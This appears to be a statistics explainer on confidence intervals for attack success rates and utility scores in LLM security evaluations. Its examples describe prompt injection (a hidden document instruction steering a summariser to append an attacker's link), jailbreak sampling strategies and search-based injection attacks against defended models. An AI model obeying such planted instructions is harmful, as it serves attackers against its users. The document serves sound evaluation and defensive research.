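# Confidence intervals for attack success rates and utility scores in LLM security evaluations

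## What attack success rates and utility scores measure, and why they need intervals

A security evaluation of a large language model usually yields two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that work, and the utility score measures how well the model still does its ordinary job with defenses against those attacks in place. Both numbers come from a limited set of test inputs, and a different set of the same kind would have given somewhat different results. A confidence interval gives a range around the reported figure that shows how large that variation could be.

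### A planted instruction in a document

Suppose an assistant summarises documents for its users. An attacker hides an instruction in one of the documents, telling the assistant to end its summary with a link to the attacker's website. If the assistant follows the instruction instead of just summarising it, the attacker has steered the assistant without interacting with it directly. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One trial consists of giving the assistant one such document and recording whether the attack succeeds. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful trials k divided by the number of trials n, so if the assistant adds the link in 12 of 100 trials, the ASR is 12%.

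A judge, which can be a rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether each attack succeeded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, used two kinds of judge on summaries. When an attack leaves a reliable mark on the summary, such as a scam link, an emoji or text in the wrong language, a program checked for that mark. For the other attack types, a separate language model applied a strict yes-or-no rubric. Because a model may produce an emoji without an attack, the study also ran the clean documents and subtracted their apparent success rate. This correction is sensible, but it makes the result a difference between two proportions instead of a single proportion, k out of n.

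A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make attacks fail, such as extra training or a filter that scans documents before the assistant reads them. A filter that blocked every document would reduce the ASR to zero but leave the assistant useless, so evaluators also report a utility score. For a summariser, they can compare each summary with a reference text and score the similarity by shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) or by the closeness of word vectors (BERTScore). For tasks with a checkable outcome, they measure the share completed. They can make either measurement with or without an attack present.

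A defence with a low ASR can have high or low utility. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections and builds test cases from the classification. In its tests, the ASR was 17.5% with no defence and 7.5% with either DeBERTa or PromptArmor, but utility was 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. A third defence, CaMeL, had the lowest ASR, 2.5%, but a utility of only 27.5%.

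### What the rate is a rate of

A result of "12 of 100" needs no interval if it only describes what happened with those hundred documents. But readers also want to know how the assistant will fare with other documents. For that purpose, the hundred documents are a sample, and the wider collection they represent is the population.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what this population is. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability, and argue that this quantity has no definite value until the evaluator has written down a threat model. Their version of a threat model has three components:

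- a success criterion, which defines exactly which outputs count as undesirable;
- a distribution over the attacker's goals, from which the test goals are supposed to be a sample;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

In practice, a judge approximates the success criterion and the benchmark's prompts approximate the distribution of goals. Either approximation may be poor. The paper also distinguishes a criterion's precision from its relevance. For example, a criterion that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety.

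Recent papers use the term "attack success" for different criteria. *AttackEval* (2026), a study of 250 injection prompts, counts an attack as successful when it gets past the defence and reaches the model. *Confidently Wrong* counts that as a miss by the detector and checks separately whether the model followed the injected instruction. An attack can get past the defence without the model following it, so the two rates estimate different quantities even on identical prompts.

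The number of attempts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had 31%. But the first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request (eight samples at each of 49 text-generator settings) and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second submitted a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Repeated attempts alone could therefore produce a very high ASR.

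The same researchers tested this suspicion on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each of 160 undisguised harmful requests at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier large comparison reported a rate of 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. The definition of a trial therefore has to include the number of attempts allowed, because a best-of-392 rate is not comparable with a one-attempt rate, however narrow its interval.

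So an interval around the 12% applies only to further documents of the same kind, carrying injections from the same source, given to the same assistant with the same settings and scored by the same judge. It doesn't cover every possible attack, and new injections written by an attacker who has studied the defence fall outside this population. Even for this population, the interval treats the benchmark as a random sample, which most benchmarks are not. The 250 prompts in *AttackEval*, for example, are hand-written to be diverse and to resemble documented attacks. The population behind such a set is roughly "prompts that the same people would have written in the same way", which is vague but still narrower than "prompt injection".

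### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If many evaluators each drew their own set of n documents from the population, their ASRs would scatter around the true probability p. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. For a proportion it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), and because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed rate. With 12 successes in 100 trials, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many trials.

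A confidence interval expresses this scatter as a range. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) give the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition: a 95% confidence interval is the output of a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Suppose the true attack success probability is 10% and a thousand laboratories each test a fresh set of 100 documents. With a procedure whose coverage is exactly 95%, about 950 of their intervals would include 10%. A procedure with coverage above its stated level is conservative, and its intervals are usually wider.

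The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the chance, before the data come in, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true rate. It is not the chance that one particular interval, say 6% to 20%, contains the true rate, because that interval is already fixed and either contains it or doesn't. Neyman asked whether the probability carries over to an interval already computed, and answered "obviously in the negative".

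Morey and colleagues use an extreme example to show that a procedure's confidence level can differ from the probability that a particular interval is right. Their procedure takes two independent measurements from a continuous population. It reports an interval containing every number if the first measurement is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This covers the true mean in half of all samples, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who saw the reported interval would give it a 50% chance of containing the mean, because an interval of every number must contain it and an empty one can't. Stating the probability that the true rate lies in a particular range requires a Bayesian interval, which adds an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

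*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found misunderstandings in every group. Participants often mistook confidence intervals for probability ranges around the true value.

Statisticians disagree about whether the width of a confidence interval measures the precision of an estimate. Morey and colleagues deny any necessary connection between the two. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, says that width does measure precision when the statistical model is correct. The guide's position seems workable for attack success rates (ASRs). The usual intervals for a proportion are never empty, and they narrow as trials accumulate,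 so a wide one suggests a small sample. The guide's condition is harder to meet, because the stated 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds. For an ASR, these assumptions include independent trials and a judge that makes no mistakes.

### Small benchmarks and rates near zero

Most of the benchmarks are small. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety evaluations for language models, reports that commonly used sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts. HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JBB-Behaviors 100. Researchers often cut the sets down further to save computing time, and the paper cites evaluations on 159, 100, 50 and 40 prompts. In its worked example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. At the same success rate, the interval would extend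 more than 15 points in either direction with 40 prompts, and a little over 4 with 500.

Utility test sets can be even smaller. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes a model trained to resist prompt injection, measures utility on 9,160 items from one benchmark. For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, it uses only 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 37 from WASP, so one task changes the WASP score by 2.7 percentage points.

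In 2024 OpenAI researchers reported that their reasoning model o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues re-examined this claim by comparing o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets in the report. They had no exact counts, so they estimated them by measuring a published figure.

| Correct responses | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference | p-value |
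|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests refused) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 8.6 points | about 0.004 |
| XSTest (harmless requests answered) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 4.0 points | about 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. On StrongREJECT the difference is about 2.9 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. On XSTest it is only about 1.55 times, too small to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The claim needs both improvements, so the public data alone leave it inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues say the original finding still stands because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets. Outside researchers mostly lack such datasets. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples, although both models answered the same prompts, and a test that used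 the pairing could give a different p-value.

Good defences make the problem worse, because they push the ASR towards zero. On the existing benchmark cases that *The Devil is in the Context* selected, every configuration had an ASR of zero, with or without the defence. The standard error formula then also gives zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. An attack with a true success probability of 5% would fail all 40 attempts in about one evaluation out of eight.

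When attack success rates are near zero, the ranking of defences can also depend on a few successful attacks. The same paper's rates for its newly generated cases are all multiples of 2.5 percentage points, as they would be for a set of 40 cases. If the set was that size, CaMeL's lead over PromptArmor in security is a difference of two successful attacks, one versus three.

### Counts and scores

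Beyer and colleagues observe that safety papers rarely report uncertainty, and those that do have no common method. *Meta-SecAlign* and *SecPO* (2026), which proposes another way to train models against injection, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from the exact distribution of a count. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval, which relies on a normal approximation. Other papers use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data to measure how much the result varies. *AttackEval* draws 200 such samples for each category of 25 prompts. *MemForm* (2026), on attacks that poison an agent's memory, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), on injections that tamper with the agent's task, resample whole cases so that related attacks stay together.

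The choice depends first on what kind of number needs the interval. If the trials are independent and each has success probability p, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

P(k successes) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Only p is unknown in the formula. For any candidate value of p, the formula gives the probability of every possible count, which is all an exact interval requires. The formula still holds when some documents are much easier to exploit than others, as long as the evaluator draws them independently from the population and tries each one once, because p is then the average probability of success over that population. It also applies to utility when utility is a share of completed tasks, and *Meta-SecAlign* calculates Clopper–Pearson intervals for its utility rates too.

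The standard error of a mean ROUGE-L or BERTScore cannot be calculated from the mean and the number of documents alone. The scores of individual summaries are continuous and may cluster tightly, spread out evenly, or split into a large group of good summaries and a small group of ruined ones. Two defences with the same mean over the same number of documents can therefore have quite different standard errors, unlike two defences with the same k and n. The evaluator has to estimate the spread from the individual scores, for example with the bootstrap.

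## The Clopper–Pearson interval for an attack success rate

The Clopper–Pearson interval is based on the binomial formula. Given the observed count k, it includes every value of p for which neither a count that high nor a count that low would be very unlikely. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934, and statistical software often labels it "exact".

### What the binomial model assumes

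Besides independent trials with a common success probability p, the binomial formula requires a number of trials n that the evaluator fixed in advance.

An evaluator who keeps adding attacks until the rate looks low enough violates the condition on n, but stopping early within a single trial does no harm. In *SecPO*, for example, a search program tests up to 800 versions of an injection on each of 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, moving to the next pair once a version works. Each pair's search counts as one trial, so n is 80 however many versions the program tries. Similarly, *Meta-SecAlign* runs six injection techniques on each of 208 prompts and counts a prompt as successfully attacked if any of the six works, so n is 208. Entering all 1,248 attempts as trials would estimate a different rate and make the result look more precise than 208 prompts can justify.

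The trials share a common p when the evaluator draws fresh prompts at random. If the evaluator instead reruns one fixed set, each prompt keeps its own success probability, and the number of successes varies less from run to run than the binomial formula predicts. The interval is then wider than it needs to be for the success rate on those particular prompts. Independence is doubtful in many benchmarks because related trials tend to succeed or fail together. For example, the 80 pairs in *SecPO* come from only 16 user tasks and 14 attacker tasks.

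### Inverting two one-sided tests

The summariser added the attacker's link in 12 of 100 trials. If p were 5%, the probability of 12 or more successes would be only 0.4%, so 5% is too low to plausibly explain the result. If p were 25%, the probability of 12 or fewer successes would be 0.1%, so 25% is too high. A value of 10% passes both checks, since 12 or more successes would occur in about 30% of evaluations and 12 or fewer in about 80%.

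Each check is a one-sided test, which means that it looks for a surprising result in one direction only. A 95% interval permits a total error α of 5%, and Clopper and Pearson gave half of it to each test. The limits of the interval are the values of p at which the two tests are just on the point of rejecting:

P(at least k successes, if p = lower limit) = α/2

P(at most k successes, if p = upper limit) = α/2

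Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test. An ordinary test checks one particular value of p against the data, and inverting it means collecting all the values that the test doesn't reject. When k is 0, no value of p is too low to explain the result, so the lower limit is 0. When k equals n, no value is too high, so the upper limit is 1.

For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 6.4% to 20.0%, extending 5.6 points below the observed rate and 8.0 points above it. The asymmetry is correct because a low rate leaves less room for error below it than above it.

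### The beta-quantile form

A direct formula gives both limits without a search over values of p. Its derivation starts with a simulation of the evaluation that draws n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, one per trial, and counts a trial as a success if its number is at most p. The number of successes then has the binomial distribution. Raising p can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so the probability of at least k successes always increases with p. Each of the two equations therefore has only one solution.

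The simulation produces at least k successes precisely when the kth smallest of the random numbers is no greater than p. So the probability of at least k successes equals the probability that the kth smallest number falls at or below p. For that number to fall at a point x, one number must land at x, k − 1 numbers below it and n − k above it. This gives a probability density proportional to

xᵏ⁻¹ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

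which is the density of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The lower limit is the point that cuts off the bottom α/2 of this distribution.

For the upper limit, "at most k successes" is the opposite of "at least k + 1 successes". The same reasoning, with k + 1 in place of k, leads to a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and the limit is the point that cuts off its top α/2. Writing Beta(q; a, b) for the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q, the interval is:

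lower limit = Beta(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = Beta(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

The Python library SciPy calculates these points with the function `beta.ppf`. The two conditions in the code handle the cases where no attack succeeds or every attack succeeds.

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

k, n, alpha = 12, 100, 0.05
lower = beta.ppf(alpha / 2, k, n - k + 1) if k > 0 else 0.0
upper = beta.ppf(1 - alpha / 2, k + 1, n - k) if k < n else 1.0
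```

SciPy also has a ready-made version, `binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(method="exact")`, which returns the same limits.

With k = 75 and n = 150, the code gives 41.7% to 58.3%, the same interval as in Beyer and colleagues' worked example. The shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 42.0% to 58.0%. The exact calculation therefore makes little difference for a mid-range rate and a sample of this size, but it makes a large difference when few attacks succeed.

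### When no attack succeeds

If every attack fails, the upper limit needs no beta distribution. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α/2 and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

The 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.1% for 0 successes in 50 trials, and from 0 to 3.6% for 0 in 100. A hundred consecutive failures are therefore still compatible with an attack that works once in every 30 attempts.

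These limits are two-sided, so the formula uses 2.5% for the upper limit and leaves the other 2.5% for errors in the opposite direction. With zero successes, the lower limit is 0, and the true rate can't be below that. An evaluator who planned from the start to report only an upper limit can use the full 5% for it. This one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 trials and 3.0% for 100.

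Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the one-sided limit is close to 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. The corresponding approximation for the two-sided limit is 3.7/n, because ln 0.025 is about −3.69.

| Trials, all failed | Two-sided 95% upper limit | One-sided 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
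|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.85% | 25.89% | 30.00% |
| 50 | 7.11% | 5.82% | 6.00% |
| 84 | 4.30% | 3.50% | 3.57% |
| 100 | 3.62% | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 560 | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| 949 | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.32% |

The rule of three always slightly overestimates the one-sided upper limit, but the error is negligible beyond about 50 trials. Confusing one-sided and two-sided limits causes a bigger discrepancy. An evaluator who reports "95% confidence that the rate is below 3%" after 100 attacks have all failed is using the one-sided limit. The two-sided 95% interval for the same data has an upper limit of 3.6%.

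The evaluator has to choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided limit before seeing the results. Suppose someone normally reports two-sided intervals but switches to the one-sided limit whenever no attack succeeds, because it looks better. If the true rate is 3% and n is 100, a count of zero occurs in 4.8% of evaluations, and the reported limit of 2.95% is then below the true rate. Counts of eight or more occur in another 1.1%, and their intervals also miss the true rate. The coverage is therefore 94.2%, below the stated 95%, even though both formulas are correct.

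### Unanimous votes

When every trial succeeds, the same algebra gives an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of (α/2)^(1/n). In *SecPO*, the search-based attacks broke undefended models on all 1,024 prompts of one benchmark, so the 95% interval runs from 99.6% to 100%.

Unanimity also matters inside some defences. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses amount to a jailbreak. The mathematical guarantee for such a scheme requires confidence that the winning verdict is the more probable one for a random copy, so the lower limit on that verdict's probability must exceed one half. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates how many votes this takes at the two-sided 5% level. Five unanimous votes give a lower limit of 0.025^(1/5), or 47.8%, which is too low. Six give 54.1%, so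 six is the smallest number of votes that can support a guarantee.

A single dissenting vote raises the requirement considerably, since six votes out of seven give a lower limit of only 42.1%. With ten copies, the number the audit used for SmoothLLM, nine matching votes are enough (55.5%) but eight are not (44.4%). The guarantee requires only a lower limit, and with a one-sided 5% level instead of a two-sided one, five unanimous votes would pass (54.9%). The binomial model suits this use better than it suits most benchmarks, because the defence itself draws the random alterations independently.

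### Why coverage never falls below the stated level

The attraction of the Clopper–Pearson interval is a guarantee that holds for every sample size and every true rate. The proof is short. Fix a true value of p, and consider first the evaluations with so few successes that the whole interval lies below p. This happens when the observed count k satisfies

P(at most k successes) < α/2

with the probability calculated at the true p. Let c be the largest count that satisfies the condition. Every smaller count satisfies it too, because its tail probability is smaller still. The chance of an interval that lies too low is therefore the chance of observing at most c successes, and by the definition of c this is less than α/2. If no count satisfies the condition, the chance is zero.

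By the same argument, counts so large that the whole interval lies above p also occur with probability less than α/2. The total chance of missing p is therefore less than α. This holds for every p and n, so a 95% interval always has coverage of at least 95%.

In practice the coverage is higher than 95%, because successes come in whole numbers. With n = 100 and a true rate of 10%, the intervals for 0 to 4 successes lie entirely below 10%, and these counts have a combined probability of 2.4%. Including 5 successes would raise the total to 5.8%, above the permitted 2.5%, so the interval for 5 successes has to contain 10%. The intervals for 17 or more successes lie entirely above 10%. These counts have a combined probability of 2.1%, and including 16 would raise it to 4.0%. The intervals therefore miss the true rate in 4.4% of evaluations, and the coverage is 95.6%.

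The surplus grows when the true rate is close to zero, as it is under a good defence. At a true rate of 1%, even zero successes in 100 trials give an interval that reaches 3.6%, so no count is low enough to cause a miss and half of the permitted error goes unused. The interval misses the true rate only when there are four or more successes, which happens with probability 1.8%, so the coverage is 98.2%. A nominal 95% interval has at least 97.5% coverage whenever the true rate is below the upper limit for zero successes.

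"Exact" describes the probabilities used in the calculation, while the coverage is only guaranteed to be *at least* 95%. Larger samples reduce the excess coverage because each possible count has a smaller probability. Critics think the guarantee doesn't justify the extra width, and the Wilson interval avoids much of that width by giving up the guarantee. For a claim that a defence keeps the attack rate below some limit, the guarantee seems worth having, because underestimating the attack rate is the more harmful error.

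### The interval does not come from a uniform prior

Beyer and colleagues say that the Clopper–Pearson interval follows from a uniform prior for p, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible before the test. This is a mistake, although it doesn't affect their worked example. Bayesian intervals require a prior, but the Clopper–Pearson derivation doesn't use one.

A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior differs from the Clopper–Pearson interval. Bayes' rule multiplies the constant prior by the probability of the observed data, which is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and this gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The 95% Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end of this distribution. Clopper–Pearson instead takes its lower limit from a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and its upper limit from one with parameters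 k + 1 and n − k. No single prior produces both limits, because the lower one corresponds to a prior concentrated near zero and the upper one to a prior concentrated near 100%.

| Successes | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 150 | 41.7% to 58.3% | 42.1% to 57.9% |
| 1 of 208 | 0.01% to 2.65% | 0.12% to 2.64% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7.11% | 0.05% to 6.98% |

In their example, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point at each end. When successes are rare, the lower limits differ by a large factor. With one success in 208 trials, the uniform prior gives a lower limit about ten times as high as the Clopper–Pearson limit.

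The uniform prior also loses the coverage guarantee. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 0.01%. An evaluation with 50 trials will almost always record zero successes, and the interval from the uniform prior will start at 0.05%, above the true rate. Any larger count would move the interval further up, so the coverage at that rate is zero. This isn't a flaw in Bayesian intervals, which are meant for a different question, but an evaluator who uses the uniform-prior formula and labels the result "Clopper–Pearson" is claiming a coverage guarantee that the interval doesn't have.

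### Intervals in recent evaluations

An appendix to *Meta-SecAlign* gives 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for its main results on 15 measures of utility and attack success. The researchers calculated them from the published percentages rather than the original counts, multiplying each percentage by the number of test items and rounding to the nearest whole number. For example, an ASR of 0.5% on 208 prompts gives 1.04 successes, rounded to 1, and the interval is 0.01% to 2.65%.

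That reconstruction is reliable for small benchmarks. With 208 prompts, one extra success changes the rate by almost half a point, so a percentage with one decimal place identifies the count. With more than about 1,000 items, more than one count may round to the same percentage. The largest benchmark in the table, TaskTracker, has 31,134 items and a reported ASR of 0.2%. The reconstructed count is 62, with an interval of 0.15% to 0.26%, but any count from 47 to 77 would also round to 0.2%. The interval would be roughly 0.11% to 0.20% for a count of 47 and 0.20% to 0.31% for 77, so rounding adds about as much uncertainty as sampling. The paper calls its intervals approximate, but publishing k and n would remove the uncertainty from rounding.

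The smallest test in the table is the utility measure of WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, which has 37 tasks. The defended model completed 22 (59.5%), with an interval from 42.1% to 75.3%, and the undefended model completed 23. This one-task difference is the largest drop, in percentage points, on any of the paper's eight utility benchmarks. The drop is small, but the interval is 33 points wide, so the result is weak evidence that the extra training preserved the model's browsing ability.

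WASP's security results are no more informative. The ASR for completed attacks fell from 2.4% (two successes) without the defence to zero with it, on 84 trials. The interval for the defended model extends to 4.3%, so it includes the undefended model's rate. AgentDojo provides much better evidence because its 949 trials include many successful attacks on the undefended model. The ASR on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% (interval 12.6% to 17.2%) to 1.9% (interval 1.1% to 3.0%).

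*SecPO* reports the same kind of interval. None of the 949 attacks on the defended model succeeded on AgentDojo's fixed injections, giving an interval of 0 to 0.4%. None of the 560 attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, giving an interval of 0 to 0.7%. The paper describes these results as "no observed attack successes", which is more careful than "0%".

When the search program could rewrite the injections, it succeeded on 7 of the 80 AgentDojo pairs, an ASR of 8.8% with an interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. This doesn't overlap the same model's other interval from the benchmark, which ends at 0.4%. Both intervals can be correct because they estimate success rates for different attacks.

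The 80 pairs are enough to show that the newly trained model is a large improvement over the earlier Meta-SecAlign training method. The search succeeded on 63 pairs against the earlier method, which gives an interval of 68.2% to 87.1%. The sample is too small to distinguish between the strongest systems, however. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the search succeeded on 9 of the same pairs, and that rate of 11.3% is well inside the newly trained model's interval.

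## Wilson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals for the same attack counts

Several other methods compute a 95% interval from k successes in n trials, and most usually give a narrower interval than Clopper–Pearson. The choice hardly matters for mid-range rates, but when all 50 attacks in a test fail, the upper limit ranges from 0% to 7.1% depending on the method.

### Four more formulas

The normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval, adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. With p̂ for the observed rate k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

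p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This standard error is zero when no attack succeeds. In 1927 the American statistician Edwin Wilson avoided the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of the observed rate. His interval contains every p that lies within z of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Suppose that 0 of 50 attacks succeed. If p were 5%, the standard error would be 3.1 percentage points and the observed zero would be 1.6 standard errors away, so 5% stays in the interval. If p were 10%, the standard error would be 4.2 points and the zero would be 2.4 standard errors away, so 10% drops out. Solving for the values exactly z standard errors away gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are:

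(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z/(n + z²)] × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The first term is the centre of the interval. It equals the success rate after adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data, which pulls the interval towards 50%. With no observed successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²).

The two Bayesian intervals differ only in their priors. One uses the uniform prior from the previous section, and the other uses the Jeffreys prior. Named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, this is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and it gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%. In the same notation as before, the limits are:

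uniform prior: Beta(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) and Beta(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

Jeffreys: Beta(0.025; k + ½, n − k + ½) and Beta(0.975; k + ½, n − k + ½)

Each Jeffreys parameter is the average of the corresponding parameters that Clopper–Pearson uses for its lower and upper limits. By convention, the lower Jeffreys limit is 0 when k is 0, and the upper limit is 1 when k equals n.

SciPy calculates all three alternatives to Wald:

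```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

k, n = 1, 50
wilson = binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
uniform = beta.interval(0.95, k + 1, n - k + 1)
jeffreys = beta.interval(0.95, k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5)
```

The next table shows every method's interval for the same three results. It includes the percentile bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n outcomes with replacement from the observed ones, recalculates the rate each time, and takes the middle 95% of those rates.

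| Method | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −1.88% to 5.88% | 4.12% to 15.88% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6% | 5% to 16% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.88% | 0.22% to 8.97% | 5.26% to 17.01% |
| Uniform prior | 0.05% to 6.98% | 0.48% to 10.45% | 5.56% to 17.46% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.13% | 0.35% to 10.50% | 5.52% to 17.44% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.11% | 0.05% to 10.65% | 4.90% to 17.62% |

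For 10 successes in 100 attacks, the last four methods agree to within about 0.7 percentage points at either end. For 0 in 50, Jeffreys gives a much lower upper limit than the other three. If the true rate were 5%, all 50 attacks would fail in 7.7% of evaluations, and each time the Jeffreys interval would end just below the true rate. With Clopper–Pearson, the chance that the interval ends below the true rate is at most 2.5%.

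### The unreliable Wald interval

The main problem with the Wald interval is its unreliable coverage, though it can also include negative attack rates or imply certainty after only 50 trials. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed that its coverage is erratic and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted". In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they called its coverage "persistently poor", although the interval was then in almost universal use.

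The Wald interval's coverage can change sharply when one trial is added. If an attack has a true success rate of 2%, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 94.6% with 147 trials, close to the nominal 95%, but only 79.5% with 148. The extra trial moves the upper limit for one success from just above 2% to just below it, so the interval misses the true rate whenever an evaluation records exactly one success, which is common at this rate. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a somewhat larger sample makes the Wald interval more reliable.

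### Why resampling fails when successes are rare

For success-or-failure data, a single number, p, determines the whole distribution, so the bootstrap gains no advantage from making few assumptions about its shape. The bootstrap replaces p with the observed rate, k/n, so the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with success probability k/n. The percentile limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of that distribution, divided by n, and can be calculated without simulation.

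If no attack succeeds, every bootstrap resample contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taking more resamples doesn't change this.

With 1 success in 50 trials, 36% of bootstrap resamples contain no successes and 98% contain three or fewer, so the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 6%. But if the true rate were 10%, 3.4% of 50-trial evaluations would still produce at most one success, which is too many to rule out 10% at the 2.5% level. The Clopper–Pearson interval includes 10%, with an upper limit of 10.65%.

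The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count, while the bootstrap measures how much the count would vary if the observed rate were the true one. The two give similar results for mid-range rates, because the variation barely changes between neighbouring rates. Near zero the variation changes quickly, so a bootstrap that starts from an observed rate of 2% leaves out the much larger variation that a true rate of 10% would produce.

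*AttackEval* is a useful test case, with 25 prompts and 200 resamples per category. Its results table lists 40 attack success rates, for ten attack categories under four settings. The paper shows the intervals only as error bars in a chart, but they can be calculated from the counts.

With no defence, the rate is 100% in all ten categories. Resampling 25 successes can only produce 25 successes, so these ten bootstrap intervals have zero width, whereas Clopper–Pearson would give 86.3% to 100%. Zero width is correct here because any prompt that reaches the model counts as a success, so the rate without a filter is 100% by definition and has no sampling error. In a study that checked whether the model obeyed the injection, bootstrapping 25 successes out of 25 would give false certainty.

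None of the other 30 rates is 0% or 100%, so no other bootstrap interval has zero width. The lowest is 12%, or 3 of 25, for prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, tested against the strongest filter. A bootstrap with unlimited resamples would give 0% to 24%, and Clopper–Pearson gives 2.5% to 31.2%. The bootstrap's upper limit is 24% because 97.57% of the resampling distribution has six successes or fewer, barely more than the 97.5% required. With 200 resamples, the limit could easily be 28% instead.

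Intervals this wide are also a reason to avoid explaining small differences. The success rate of obfuscated prompts, which hide the instruction in an encoding such as Base64, rises from 72% against the second-strongest filter to 76% against the strongest. The paper attributes the rise to a blind spot in the stronger filter, but the difference is one prompt out of 25.

The study's 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation can't have a binomial interval, because it doesn't come from counting successes in n trials. The paper calculated it from each technique's separate success rate, assuming independence and adding a "synergy bonus", so its uncertainty depends mainly on whether that formula is right.

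### Simulations with known true rates

Researchers can measure coverage by simulating evaluations in which they know the true rate. The results depend heavily on which true rates they choose.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, n = 3, 10, 30 and 100. At n = 100, nominal 95% Wald intervals, which use the normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples also fell well short of their stated level in small samples, while Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to it.

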